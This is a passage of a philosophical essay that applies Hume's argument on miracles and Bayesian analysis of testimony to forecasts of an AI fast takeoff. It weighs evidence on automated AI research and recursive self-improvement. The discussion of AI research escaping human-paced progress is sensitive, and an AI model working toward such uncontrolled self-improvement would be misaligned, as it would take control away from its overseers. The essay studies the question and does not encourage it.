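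The reading that gives Hume's maxim some content also makes it false in many cases. It works for Fred because the test errs equally often in both directions. Real tests often do not, and witnesses are worse. As Millican says, someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight is not equally likely to mistake a log for a monster and a monster for a log. Hume knew this, since Part 2 of his essay is largely about people's appetite for wonders. The maxim also fails for lotteries, because a careless newspaper could print any of hundreds of wrong numbers and is unlikely to print any particular one. Millican now rejects the assumption that testimony has a fixed reliability whatever it reports. He would instead compare the probability of the event with the probability of that very report if the event had not happened, which brings him to Babbage's formula.

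So Hume's maxim is either true but uninformative or informative but sometimes wrong, depending on how it is read. Millican has the stronger case from the text, and the maxim he finds there is easy to repair. With separate error rates for false alarms and missed events, it becomes the credibility condition.

### Proton decay and the cost of certainty

No version of the maxim is useful if the event's prior probability is zero. If Pr(M) is zero, the left side of the credibility condition is zero however good the witness is. The straight rule, which Earman attributes to Hume, assigns a prior probability of zero to every exception to a law of nature.

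His example is the decay of the proton, a particle in the nucleus of every atom. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and have never confirmed a decay. The straight rule implies that they should be certain no proton will ever decay. Yet they have spent a great deal of time and money on experiments to detect one decaying, which would make no sense if they gave the event a probability of zero, because no result could then change their minds.

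Bayes' rule shows that the straight rule would prevent this completely. Suppose a detector records what looks like a decaying proton, and that such a signal is a billion times as probable if protons decay as if they do not. A physicist who began with odds of a million to one against decay should now put the odds at a thousand to one in favor, but one who began with a probability of zero, as the straight rule requires, must stay at zero because multiplying zero by a billion still gives zero. If she had also given any such signal a probability of zero, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero and give no answer. Earman concludes that the straight rule stultifies scientific inquiry.

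In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill tried to save Hume's argument by setting stricter requirements for establishing a law of cause and effect. But he held that once a law met them, any alleged exception was "to be disbelieved totally". This only postpones the problem, because a scientist who has met Mill's requirements still has no reason to keep looking for exceptions.

Price had seen the danger in 1767, when he accused Hume of trusting induction too much. He wrote that if a solid object lands on the same face a million times in a row, it will very probably do so again, but not certainly. He then went too far the other way and denied that any amount of experience could make it even probable that the object would always land on that face. Earman shows that on the assumptions Price took from Bayes, a law covering infinitely many cases has a probability of zero, so an exception somewhere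 is certain. Earman would let people give a law any starting probability between zero and one, and then update it on the evidence.

Hume probably did not believe what he is accused of believing. His 1761 letter is evidence against the accusation, and Vanderburgh (2005) adds in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* that Hume thought it possible that the sun will not rise tomorrow or that the next piece of bread will not nourish us. But Earman's answer is that if a miracle has a very small probability, it differs from a marvel only in degree. Hume accepts that good enough testimony can establish a marvel, so he needs a reason why better testimony could not establish a miracle, and uniform experience no longer provides one.

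Hume sometimes writes as if no inquiry were necessary. He praises the Cardinal de Retz for dismissing, without trying to disprove it, a story about a man who recovered a lost leg, and says that a miracle supported by human testimony is "more properly a subject of derision than of argument". Physicists do not dismiss proton decay this way, though experience is just as uniform against it. The credibility condition suggests why both attitudes can be reasonable. Stories of miraculous cures are common whether or not such cures happen, so one more story is weak evidence. The people who build a detector work hard to make false signals rare, so a signal would be strong evidence. The two cases differ in Pr(t given not-M), which the straight rule does not take into account.

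### Was Hume's probability a number at all?

Vanderburgh thinks it is a mistake to translate Hume's maxim into mathematical probability. Mathematical probability, which grew out of letters about dice that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654, runs from zero for what cannot be true to one for what must be true. According to Vanderburgh, who builds on the work of Dorothy Coleman and L. Jonathan Cohen, Hume was using an older scale that runs from "not proved" to "proved". A claim at the bottom of that scale lacks support but has not been shown to be false. Cohen called this kind of probability "Baconian", after Francis Bacon, although it predates Bacon by centuries.

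Probability without exact numbers was used mainly in law. Roman and medieval courts normally required two witnesses or a notarised document for a full proof. Medieval commentators added the half proof, such as a single witness or a private document, and two half proofs could convict. Attempts to be more exact did not go well. A collection of partly forged church documents from about 850 required seventy-two witnesses to convict a bishop, forty-four for a priest and seven for a doorkeeper. Courts still refuse to say what percentage "beyond reasonable doubt" stands for. Scientists can be just as reluctant to give numbers. Most would say that the big bang theory is far more probable than its old rival, the steady-state theory, but very few would say how many times more.

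The standard Bayesian reply is the Dutch book argument. If someone's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, each of which they consider fair, that will lose them money whatever happens. Vanderburgh answers that this assumes beliefs come in numerical degrees. He seems to be right that the argument shows how people with such beliefs should arrange them, but not that everyone must have them. He also admits that he has not settled which kind of probability suits the evidence for miracles, and claims only that Hume's approach is plausible and that the burden of proof lies with those who want numbers.

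The defence has two weaknesses as history. Hume recommends subtracting cases to know "the exact force of the superior evidence", which is arithmetic, even if it is bad probability theory. The courts' two-witness rule also fits poorly as a source for his argument, because it requires two witnesses whether the charge is likely or far-fetched, while Hume's main point is that an unlikely story needs better witnesses than a likely one.

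Fred's test is a harder case for the defence, because it does not depend on what Hume had in mind. Suppose Fred knows only that the test is very reliable and the condition very rare. He cannot tell from this whether to worry, because he also needs to know whether the test's mistakes are rarer than the condition. He can judge that without exact numbers, just as he can tell which of two baths is hotter without a thermometer, but he still has to make the comparison. Words like "probable" and "highly probable" also would not help him much if he took a second test and wanted to combine the results. Vanderburgh therefore has a good argument against false precision, but people still need to consider base rates.

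He also suggests that a more extraordinary claim should have to meet a higher threshold for reasonable belief, and so needs more extraordinary evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the threshold can stay at 50%, because a claim with a low prior already needs stronger evidence to reach it. Someone who gives a claim a low prior and then also demands 99% instead of 50%, merely because the claim is extraordinary, counts its improbability twice. There can be good reasons to demand more than 50%, but they concern the consequences of believing the claim, such as the harm that a mistake would do, rather than its improbability.

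### From testimony to evidence of any kind

In the credibility condition, t can be any kind of evidence, including testimony, an instrument reading, a trend on a chart or the output of a mathematical model. In each case we compare the prior probability of the claim with the chance that evidence this good would have turned up if the claim were false. That comparison is enough when the claim is improbable and the evidence would almost certainly have turned up if it were true.

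Suppose someone gives a claim one chance in ten of being true, and the evidence was certain to appear if it was. The evidence then makes the claim more likely than not if it had less than one chance in nine of appearing if the claim were false. If the evidence had only an even chance of appearing when the claim was true, that limit falls to one in eighteen. The Psychic Sam example shows why this adjustment matters, since a prediction can be very unlikely to come from a fraud and just as unlikely to come from anyone else.

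Judging a piece of evidence requires estimating how often it would appear if the claim were false, which is harder than asking how well it fits the claim. Fred asked only how well his result fit. A clinic can make this estimate by testing a large number of healthy people. Nobody can run such a trial for a claim about something that has never happened, such as an intelligence explosion, so the estimate has to come from somewhere else.

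## Can ordinary evidence establish a very improbable event?

Richard Price thought that ordinary evidence establishes very improbable events every day. In the reply to Hume that Earman reprints, Price says it is common for "the slightest testimony to overcome an almost infinite improbability". His best example is a lottery. Before the draw, the odds against the tickets coming out in any particular order are enormous, yet when somebody tells us the order, we believe it. Hume's diminution principle, that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the reported event is, seems to imply that we should not believe it.

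Price also imagined a newspaper that reports mainly uncommon facts, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man reaching his hundredth year, and gets two out of three of them right. Suppose a reader rejects nine of these reports because each event is rarer than a mistake in the paper. At that rate of accuracy, the reader has rejected six true reports. This reasoning is sound only because Price assumes that the paper's record holds for uncommon facts in particular. A good record on ordinary news would not support the same conclusion, and no paper has a record on events of a kind that has never happened.

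Price went further and claimed that improbability by itself never weakens honest testimony. If a witness's senses are wrong one time in ten, Price thought, we should be 90% sure of whatever he reports, because his testimony "communicates its own probability" to the event. This is true for some events but badly wrong for others.

### The same witness at a lottery and an urn

Laplace worked out the difference in 1814, and Earman uses Laplace's two cases to test Hume's principle. Both involve a witness who is right nine times in ten.

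In the lottery, someone draws one number out of 1,000, and the witness announces number 79. When she is wrong, she is equally likely to name any of the 999 wrong numbers. Her announcement can come about in two ways, with these probabilities:

- 79 came up and she says so: 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000
- another number came up and she says 79: 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000

A true report is nine times as probable as a false one, so we should be 90% sure that 79 came up. The two 999s cancel, and the same happens with any number of tickets, so Price was right about the lottery.

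In the other case, someone draws a ball from an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and the witness says it is white. She mistakes black for white as often as white for black. The probabilities are now:

- the ball is white and she says so: 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000
- the ball is black and she says white: 999/1,000 × 1/10 = 999/10,000

Only 9 in every 1,008 reports of "white", or one in 112, are true. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 draws of each kind.

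| | Lottery, report of "79" | Urn, report of "white" |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 9 | 9 |
| False reports | 1 | 999 |
| Chance that a report is true | 90% | about 0.9% |
| Bayes factor | 8,991 | 9 |

The witness is equally careless in both cases, and both events had one chance in 1,000. But her mistakes about the lottery are spread across all the wrong numbers, so very few of them are reports of 79, while every mistake about a black ball from the urn is a report of "white". The strength of her evidence depends on how probable that particular false report was, which we can't learn from her general error rate alone.

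The gap widens as the events become less probable. With a million tickets, the Bayes factor of her lottery report rises to about nine million, just enough to keep the report 90% likely to be true. With a million balls, the factor for a report of "white" is still 9, so that report has only one chance in 111,112 of being true.

Price got his own urn case wrong. He imagined a man taking a ball in the dark from a heap of 100, and a witness who errs one time in ten reporting that it was black. Price said the odds that the ball was black would be nine to one whether the heap held 33 black balls, ten or only one. If the witness confuses the colours equally often in both directions, the correct probabilities are about 82%, 50% and 8%. Millican observes that Price treats the chance that a witness will report truly as the chance that a given report is true. The witness still recognises nine black balls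 in ten, but when 99 of the balls are white, most of his reports of "black" are about white ones.

So Hume's diminution principle holds for the urn and fails for the lottery. Earman likewise finds the Roman saying about Cato only partly true. For any witness who sometimes makes the kind of error in the urn example, there is a story too improbable to believe on that witness's word. It doesn't follow that some story is too improbable for every possible witness, because however many black balls the urn holds, a low enough error rate would make a report of "white" credible.

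A miracle report can resemble either the urn or the lottery. Earman considers a witness who says that a man walked across a lake. The case is like the urn if the only alternative is an empty lake, which always looks the same. It is more like the lottery if the alternatives look different from one another, such as an empty lake and a man hanging from a balloon by thin wires. Earman concludes that no general answer is possible, which seems right, since the answer depends on the details of each case.

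### When one mistake is more likely than the others

The lottery result depends on the witness having no reason to prefer one wrong number to another. Laplace also considered a witness with a large stake on number 79. Suppose that when she deceives us, she has one chance in nine of naming it, instead of one in 999. The probability that she falsely announces 79 rises from 1/10,000 to 111/10,000, while the probability that she truthfully announces it stays at 9/10,000. Her report is now only 7.5% likely to be true. If her stake also made her certain to announce 79 whenever it was drawn, that probability would still be only about 8%.

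Because of her interest, the lottery now works like the urn, and the number of tickets matters too. If the lottery had a million tickets and she were equally tempted, her report would have about one chance in 12,000 of being true.

Price knew about this danger and limited his claim about honest testimony to allow for it. He noticed that we readily believe that number 1,500 came out first in a lottery but hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally improbable. He also imagined a man who says he passed the Guildhall in London during a draw and heard his own age, the day of the month and the year come up together. We would hardly believe him, but if he told us only the numbers and we noticed the coincidence ourselves, we would have no more reason to doubt him than usual.

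In Price's most instructive case, some people bet that a particular number will be drawn first. A man who knows about the bet but has no stake in it later tells them that the number did come first. Price thinks they would doubt him but would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet, because the stranger probably had no reason to name that number unless it had come first. So even when a witness has no money at stake, a hope, a fear, a famous prediction or anything else that makes one false answer come to mind more easily than the rest is enough to make the lottery result fail.

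### Millican's revised maxim

Millican uses the point about particular false reports to repair Hume's maxim. In his version, testimony can raise the probability of an initially improbable event above 50% only if a false report of that particular event, by testimony of that kind, would be less probable than the event itself.

The revised maxim follows from the credibility condition. Let *m* again be the event's prior probability, *a* the chance of the report if the event happened, and *b* the chance of the report if it did not. The condition is then *ma* > (1 − *m*)*b*. Millican assumes that *m* is less than 1 − *a*, the chance that the event would go unreported if it happened. So *a* is less than 1 − *m*, and *ma* is less than *m*(1 − *m*). The condition therefore requires (1 − *m*)*b* to be less than *m*(1 − *m*), and dividing by 1 − *m* gives *b* < *m*.

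The lottery report passes this test, since the chance of a false report of 79 is about one in 10,000, while the chance of 79 being drawn is one in 1,000. The report of a white ball fails because the witness will call a black ball white one time in ten. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, as Psychic Sam's lottery prediction showed.

Millican tests Hume's original maxim on a daily prize draw with four possible outcomes. Outcome A occurs about 99% of the time, and B, C and D are each a hundred times rarer than the one before. A newspaper prints the right outcome 97% of the time, and when it errs, it is equally likely to print any of the three wrong ones. Its reports of A are almost always true, its reports of B are true 49% of the time, and its reports of D are true less than 0.01% of the time. Under the original maxim, we would compare the rarity of B with the paper's total error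 rate of 3%, which would put B well below the threshold for belief. Under the revised maxim, we compare it with the 1% chance that the paper will print B in particular by mistake. B occurs 0.99% of the time, so a report of B should be slightly less likely to be true than false, which matches the 49% figure.

In this example, dividing the error rate by the number of wrong answers would be enough to correct Hume. Millican doubts that any such formula would work in general, because real witnesses can go wrong in many different ways, some much more likely than others. Applying the revised maxim requires knowing how often people falsely report this type of event in these circumstances. That is largely a psychological question, which Hume took up only in Part 2 of his essay. The revised maxim therefore can't dismiss a whole class of reports all at once, as Hume hoped his would.

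### Is strong evidence common?

Mark Xu's *strong evidence is common* (2021) gives Price's objection a modern form. When someone asked Xu his name, he answered "Mark Xu". He puts the prior odds that a person has that name at one to a million, which he calls generous. He guesses that, after hearing his answer, the other person would have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said the same. If so, his answer had a Bayes factor of 20 million. Xu says we also get strong evidence when we look up a country's capital in Wikipedia or hear someone say that they can juggle. He accepts the slogan about extraordinary claims but adds that "extraordinary evidence might be more common than you think".

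Duncan Sabien, one of several commenters who objected to the post, denied that a mere assertion could provide so much evidence and suspected a sleight of hand. Rob Bensinger replied that the prior and posterior odds together determine the strength of the evidence. Bensinger is right about the arithmetic, and the lottery explains why the result is less strange than it looks. Suppose that one person in twenty gives a name that is not on their licence, and that these names are spread evenly over a million possibilities. The chance that someone not named Mark Xu would say "Mark Xu" is then one in 20 million. The evidence is strong because there are so many other names to give, even if Xu is not unusually honest.

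Another commenter pointed out that people would have been suspicious if Xu had said "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Both names are rare, but someone joking is much more likely to choose the famous one. The commenter borrowed a distinction from the philosopher William MacAskill between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are "fishy". A claim is fishy, like that of Price's man at the Guildhall, when another reasonably plausible explanation would also produce the evidence.

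Marcello Herreshoff raised a different objection, which limits Xu's argument without refuting it. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of a randomly chosen victim's licence. Then we can't be more than 99.9% sure of who someone is from their licence, however carefully we examine it. Herreshoff infers that strong evidence more often makes an improbable claim worth attention than it makes a plausible claim nearly certain.

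Xu's argument is weakest where he moves from names to skills. He says that a person needs evidence of only 200 to 1 to be 50% sure of being among the top 1% of stock market traders, and that this might be easy to get. (By Bayes' rule, 99 to 1 would be enough.) Satvik Beri, who works in data science, disputed a suggestion that a year of excellent returns would suffice. He argued that markets stay in one pattern for long periods, so a strategy may do well for a year and then perform no better than average. He added that studies of hedge funds have found that five years of results are almost no help in predicting the next year's. Xu replied that he had never said what returns would suffice. That is true, but he has shown only that the required factor is modest, not that anyone can easily obtain it.

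A parody called *weak evidence is common* gives an opposite example. Someone asks a man whether he is evil, and he says no. This hardly changes the odds, because an evil man would probably say no as well. According to the post, evidence tends to be weak when the source is likely to lie or be foolish, and this seems especially common with yes-or-no questions. A reply adds that the man's "no" is fairly strong evidence that he speaks English. So the strength of a piece of evidence depends on which claim it is evidence for.

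### A checked proof and a yes-or-no verdict

Evidence about AI includes both kinds. Suppose an AI system says that a mathematical conjecture is true. If it has been right on nine in ten such questions, and is as accurate on true conjectures as on false ones, its statement has a Bayes factor of 9, the same as the word "white" in the urn example.

Now suppose the system also supplies a proof, and a proof checker accepts it. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof, which may run to thousands of lines, only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. It also outputs yes or no, but its "yes" is far stronger evidence. Like the lottery witness, an AI system can go wrong in countless ways, but hardly any of them produce a proof that the checker accepts. Xu gives a similar example, in which the mathematics program Mathematica evaluates an expression. Mathematicians still have to make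 sure that the formal statement is the conjecture they had in mind, but they can do this without reading the proof.

The problem with the urn therefore came partly from the witness's error rate, as well as from the limit of two answers. If she called a black ball white only once in a million times, her report of "white" would be about 99.9% credible.

A verdict that an intelligence explosion has begun is much more like the original urn. Suppose an analyst reviews a year of AI progress and answers "yes". A false alarm would produce the same answer, and false alarms are easy to raise. Steady growth that doubles every 7.5 months and Bostrom's accelerating model both take 7.5 months to double the first time, so at that point an observer who knew only the size of the gain could not tell them apart. The analyst may also benefit from answering "yes", which can attract investors or publicity. Even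 an analyst with nothing to gain has heard of the intelligence explosion, as Price's man had heard of the wager.

If the analyst is right nine times in ten whichever answer is correct, the verdict has a Bayes factor of 9. It should raise a 10% probability of the explosion to 50%, but a probability of one in 1,000 to only one in 112. If the analyst instead raised false alarms three times in ten, the Bayes factor would drop to 3, and the 10% probability should rise only to 25%. Agreement among several analysts would help only to the extent that their errors are independent.

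An analyst could offer better evidence by predicting something that is harder to get right by accident, such as how long each of the next four doublings will take. If each took less time than the last, by the amounts she had predicted, this would be much stronger evidence of acceleration than her "yes", because steady growth would almost certainly have produced different figures. By contrast, a checked proof can establish a theorem beyond reasonable doubt and still be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, if AI systems improving at a steady rate would have found the proof at about the same time. How far results in mathematics and elsewhere favour an explosion depends on how much more likely those results would be in an explosion than under steady improvement.

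The "extraordinary evidence" in the slogan is therefore evidence with a high Bayes factor, which need not be dramatic or expensive. A lottery official reading out a number over the telephone can provide evidence with a Bayes factor in the millions. A year-long review of AI progress has a Bayes factor of one if it would have reached the same conclusion whether or not an intelligence explosion had begun.

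## Is a fast takeoff comparable to a miracle?

Someone who uses Hume's essay against the fast takeoff claim is comparing a predicted takeoff to a reported resurrection. A resurrection would break a law of nature, and all past experience is against it. The evidence for it is a report of a past event that nobody can go back and check. A fast takeoff differs on all of these points, although some of the differences make it harder to believe.

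### Breaking a law of nature

If AI capability rose by orders of magnitude within a year, it would not violate a law of nature, as lead hanging unsupported in the air would. "Technology improves gradually" is a generalization from past progress, and the pace of that progress has varied a good deal from one technology to another. The exception is a literal singularity, in which capability becomes infinite on a definite date. That would presumably need unlimited energy and computation, which physics does not allow as far as anyone knows. Hume's strongest argument therefore applies to this version of the claim, which Ord suspects nobody in the field believes.

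In *Of the Grounds of Disbelief*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argues that a miracle does not contradict the law of cause and effect, because people who report one are claiming that a new cause, a divine will, produced a new effect. Nobody doubts that such a cause would be strong enough, so the only improbable part is that it existed. The proposed cause of a fast takeoff is AI that does AI research. This already exists to some extent, so the doubt is instead whether it is strong enough.

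Millican makes the related complaint that Hume's argument does not address what Christians believe. They agree that the dead stay dead but believe that God made an exception, so more examples of people who stayed dead do not address the disagreement. People who expect a fast takeoff likewise agree that technology has never improved so quickly, but they think a new cause will change the pace. More examples of slow progress without that cause can't show that they are wrong. Millican still rejects miracles because no reported intervention by an invisible agent has ever clearly survived scrutiny. This reason does not apply to AI systems, whose existence is not in dispute.

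### The king who did not believe in ice

In 1690, John Locke told a story about a Dutch ambassador who was describing Holland to the king of Siam, now Thailand. The ambassador said that in cold weather the water there sometimes became so hard that people walked on it, and that it would hold up an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories because he seemed a sober and honest man, "but now I am sure you lie". Locke thought that belief in a report should depend on how well it agrees with our own experience and on how good the testimony is. An Englishman who hears that somebody walked on ice has both kinds of support, while the king had only the ambassador's word.

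The story is awkward for Hume because the king seems to have reasoned as Hume recommends and reached a false conclusion. According to Earman, the problem was already old. Thomas More had imagined a man in India who has never seen a white person and concludes that whiteness is against human nature. Hume ignored the problem in his first edition. In 1750 he added a paragraph about an Indian prince who refuses to believe in frost, then decided it was not enough and wrote a further note, which arrived so late that the printer put it on the last page.

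Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly" in rejecting the first reports of frost and naturally needed very strong testimony. But he says that frost merely failed to conform to the prince's experience and was not contrary to it. The people of Sumatra have always seen liquid water in their own climate, but they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. Putting water in such cold is "making a new experiment, the consequence of which is always uncertain".

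Hume adds that cooling water stays liquid until it reaches the freezing point and then turns solid, rather than hardening gradually. Someone who had watched water cool from 35 degrees Celsius to 5 would have seen nothing that suggested ice. Hume rightly took this as a reason for the prince to doubt the story, but it is equally a reason not to trust a long, smooth record outside the range it covers.

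Earman finds Hume's defence unconvincing. He asks why freezing is any less contrary to the prince's experience than a resurrection is to ours. Hume might answer that the experience of all humanity counts, including that of the Russians. But the prince can learn what Russians have experienced only through testimony, and Hume weighs testimony against experience. The answer also fails for early humans in Africa. While the whole species lived in a hot climate, no one had seen ice, and under the straight rule they would have given it a probability of zero.

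Hume could also say that experience counts only where the circumstances are the same. Earman replies that circumstances are never exactly the same, so experience would never count. If only the relevant circumstances must match, we have to discover which ones are relevant, and we do that by induction. All induction extends from observed cases to unobserved ones, at other times, in other places or at other temperatures. If a change of temperature could cancel the prince's evidence about water, a change of date might cancel our evidence that the sun will rise.

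Mill tried to rescue Hume's argument by separating laws of causation from regularities that merely record which properties we have found together. He put the liquidity of water in the second group. The Dutch were reporting a new kind of thing, which Mill considers "not in the slightest degree incredible". We should reject such a report only if it would be more surprising for the thing to have gone unnoticed until now than for the witnesses to be lying or mistaken. It was not at all surprising that ice had gone unnoticed in Siam. Mill thinks the king should have suspended judgment and waited for confirmation from unconnected sources.

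Earman's objection to Mill's other rule, that we should totally disbelieve any exception to an established law of causation, does not defeat this advice. Earman's own solution leads to similar advice. The prince had seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled, so he had some reason to give ice a probability above zero, and good testimony could have raised it. Earman admits that analogies are easy to find, since a believer in resurrections can point to people who revive after seeming dead. But the analogy between metal and water is better, because cooling hardens both.

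### Is automated research a new climate?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) presents the case from uniform experience. Its section on the intelligence explosion, "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation", argues that no AI design has ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and that gains from training still follow the established scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The paper also quotes a review's conclusion that the choices that matter are "controlled by humans at every stage".

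To decide how much of this experience to count, we can apply Mill's test and ask whether an intelligence explosion would have happened by now if automated research can cause one. For most of those sixty years, AI could do hardly any AI research, so the absence of an explosion was almost certain whether or not automated research leads to one. Those years, like the prince's summers, are therefore very weak evidence, with a Bayes factor close to one. Only the recent period, in which AI has done a substantial share of the work, can provide much evidence.

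That period had barely begun when *Humanity in the Age of AI* appeared in December 2025. Eight months later, Anthropic put AI's share of its research and development at about a quarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that some version of the self-improvement loop is already running.

This does not show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating AI's growing share of research as proof of sustained recursive self-improvement. Improving one component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research. Ord's examples are of this limited kind, and he calls them minor: AI has found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them.

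How we should interpret the recent pace of AI research depends on whether automation must pass a threshold before it speeds up research much. If research accelerates sharply only once AI can do nearly all of it, we should expect little acceleration now, even if a fast takeoff is coming. If each additional share of automation speeds up research by a similar amount, we should already see some effect, and not finding one would count against a takeoff. People who disagree about this can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same figures.

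There is also a good argument that automating research is just another way of adding researchers, which is a familiar process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares gains in efficiency, meaning more AI research from the same computing power, to population growth among automated researchers. The number of researchers has grown enormously since 1900, and no explosion followed. If only the amount of research labour matters, it should make little difference that the new workers are machines.

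Each side is right about part of the process. History is a fair guide to how much progress a given amount of research produces, because a problem does not become easier when a machine works on it. But history is a poor guide to how fast the supply of researchers can grow, because the supply of human researchers has never grown the way the supply of AI researchers can. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human researcher, and no discovery in AI shortens this. A copy of an AI researcher can be running on another set of chips within minutes. If a discovery halves the computing power that each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which can then look for the next discovery.

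So the sceptic can use the historical record of diminishing returns, but not the historical pace of growth. The prince was in a similar position. He could correctly infer from experience that Dutch water would quench his thirst and put out a fire, and he went wrong only about what happened to it in the cold.

### Witnesses and forecasters

Hume's witnesses say they saw something, while people who expect a fast takeoff are making a forecast. A forecast is weaker evidence in one important way, because the event it predicts can't have caused it. When a lottery official reports that number 79 has won, her report is strong evidence because the draw led her to say "79". Someone who says the day before that 79 will win gives us no evidence, unless she has fixed the draw.

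Mill, following the logician John Venn, distinguishes the improbability that a mere guess is right from the improbability that an alleged fact is true. He thinks this distinction matters here, rather than the one between past and future. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse deserves more trust than most eyewitnesses because she has observed the motions that will cause it. A forecast of a fast takeoff deserves more trust than a lottery guess but less than an astronomer's prediction. It can be only as reliable as the forecaster's knowledge of what drives AI research, and nobody has been able to test that knowledge on an earlier takeoff.

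Forecasts have the advantage that later observation can test them, whereas new evidence about the cures at the Abbé Paris's tomb is unlikely to turn up. If somebody predicts that ten years of AI progress will fit into one year before 2032, and says how to measure progress, we will eventually find out whether they were right. Many forecasts are harder to test. Another year without a takeoff can't disprove a prediction that one will happen "eventually", and neither outcome proves wrong someone who gives a takeoff a 20% chance. The king of Siam could also have waited for confirmation without harm, but a takeoff that lasted a few months would leave little time to respond once it was confirmed.

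| | Resurrection | Ice, as told to the king | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it break a known law of nature? | Yes | No | No, unless growth is literally infinite |
| What experience is against it? | Deaths in every age and country | Water in a warm climate only | Mostly research by humans |
| What kind of claim is it? | Report of a past event | Report of something that happens every winter | Forecast |
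| Could later observation settle it? | Hardly | Yes, by a journey north | Yes, if the forecast gives a date and a measure |

A fast takeoff would be unlike anything we have observed, but it wouldn't contradict our observations the way a resurrection would. It is much closer to the ice in Locke's story about the king of Siam, who had never seen water freeze and didn't believe a Dutch ambassador who told him it did. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody has seen a fast takeoff, while the ambassador was describing something he had seen himself.

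### Is it a matter of faith?

Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors took the comparison with religion further in 2012. They grouped the singularity with the miracles of Christianity as events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time. They looked for a good argument for believing in the singularity, either a deduction from secure premises or an inference from experience, and found neither. They concluded that people who believe in it are fideists, meaning that they believe on faith, but did not conclude that it will never happen.

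Commenters on *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a LessWrong discussion thread, objected that people who offer arguments for the singularity are not fideists, even if the arguments are bad. They seem to be right about the word, but the standard of proof is a more serious problem. Bringsjord and his co-authors point out that we can't be certain AI will reach the human level, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. That is true, but hardly any forecast starts from certain premises. A warning in 2015 about a coming pandemic also concerned something weighty, unseen and in the future, and the people who gave it were not relying on faith.

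An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum uses Hume to argue for a milder conclusion, that nobody should be very sure what superintelligence would do. Hume held that we learn what causes what only from experience, and nobody has experience of superintelligence. The essay objects to people coming to expect explosive progress by "sitting with" arguments for a few years. It recommends wider error bars, but says explicitly that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction.

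The essay also applies Hume's view to the machines. If knowledge comes from observation, even a very intelligent system cannot work out how to build a better AI by reasoning alone. It has to run experiments, which take time and computing power. This is a good reason to doubt the fastest takeoffs, in which superintelligence arrives within days. Whether it rules out a takeoff lasting a year is less clear, since AI experiments run on computers, some are short, and Hume's philosophy doesn't settle how many are necessary.

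Wider error bars are also a problem for confident sceptics, as a reader of the essay explained. If you think there is a 10% chance that you will later have good reason to put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, you cannot consistently put it below 0.5% today, because 10% of 5% is 0.5%.

In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes careless appeals to experience with a story about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Its spokesman tells people to ignore elaborate theories and look at the fact that everyone who invested got back 144% of their money two years later. The record may be accurate, but it is a bad guide to the future because the payments depend on a supply of new investors that will run out.

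The story is a good argument against extending a trend without asking what produces it. It is less effective against relying on experience in general, since one reason we distrust such schemes is that earlier ones collapsed. Sceptics who extend the slow growth of the past and enthusiasts who extend a steep curve of AI progress both need to ask whether the causes of the trend will persist.

### "But AI is different"

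Sceptics are mainly frustrated that believers seem to have an answer to every precedent. *But AI is Different*, an anonymous essay published in a newsletter in June 2026, describes the pattern. The sceptic points out that no company is firing its programmers to buy more computing power, and that progress still depends on building data centres. The believer replies that a system a step more capable than us would get around constraints that look binding to us.

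The essay identifies three moves behind such replies. Believers exempt superintelligence from every reference class, assume that enough intelligence can overcome any bottleneck, and find a new difference whenever the argument needs one. The author calls the premise that AI is different self-sealing, because nothing we observe in present systems could count against it. The author thinks this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk from AI at anything from 1% to 50%. The essay adds that we still disagree about what ended slavery, despite full archives, so we should expect to do even worse when we try to predict an unprecedented system by reasoning alone.

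In a comment below the essay, Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent with a stake in the matter, replies that if we know too little to say that AI can't be compared with earlier technologies, we also know too little to say that the comparison fits. Another reader adds that AI has a much clearer way of automating intellectual work than electricity or television had, so we can learn little from their history about whether AI will do it.

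Luci is right that choosing a familiar comparison needs as much justification as rejecting one. But that doesn't make all comparisons equally good, or all claims of difference. Someone who says AI is different because a trained AI researcher can be copied in minutes has given a cause, and we can measure whether research speeds up as the number of copies grows. Similarly, if the king of Siam had asked what was so different about Holland, "it is much colder" would have been a good answer because it also gives a cause. But if someone says only that a superintelligence would find a way, no measurement could count against the claim.

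A sceptic who calls every advance "just another tool", however much of the research it automates, has also stopped responding to evidence. Both sides can avoid this mistake by saying in advance which observations would change their minds.

### Stones, fusion and neutrinos

Scientists have sometimes been too sceptical of reports that conflicted with what they thought they knew. In the eighteenth century, many European scholars dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky. In 1772 a committee of the French Academy of Sciences, which included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, examined a stone that people said had fallen at Lucé. It decided that lightning had struck an ordinary stone on the ground. Nobody on the committee knew of anywhere in the sky that a stone could come from.

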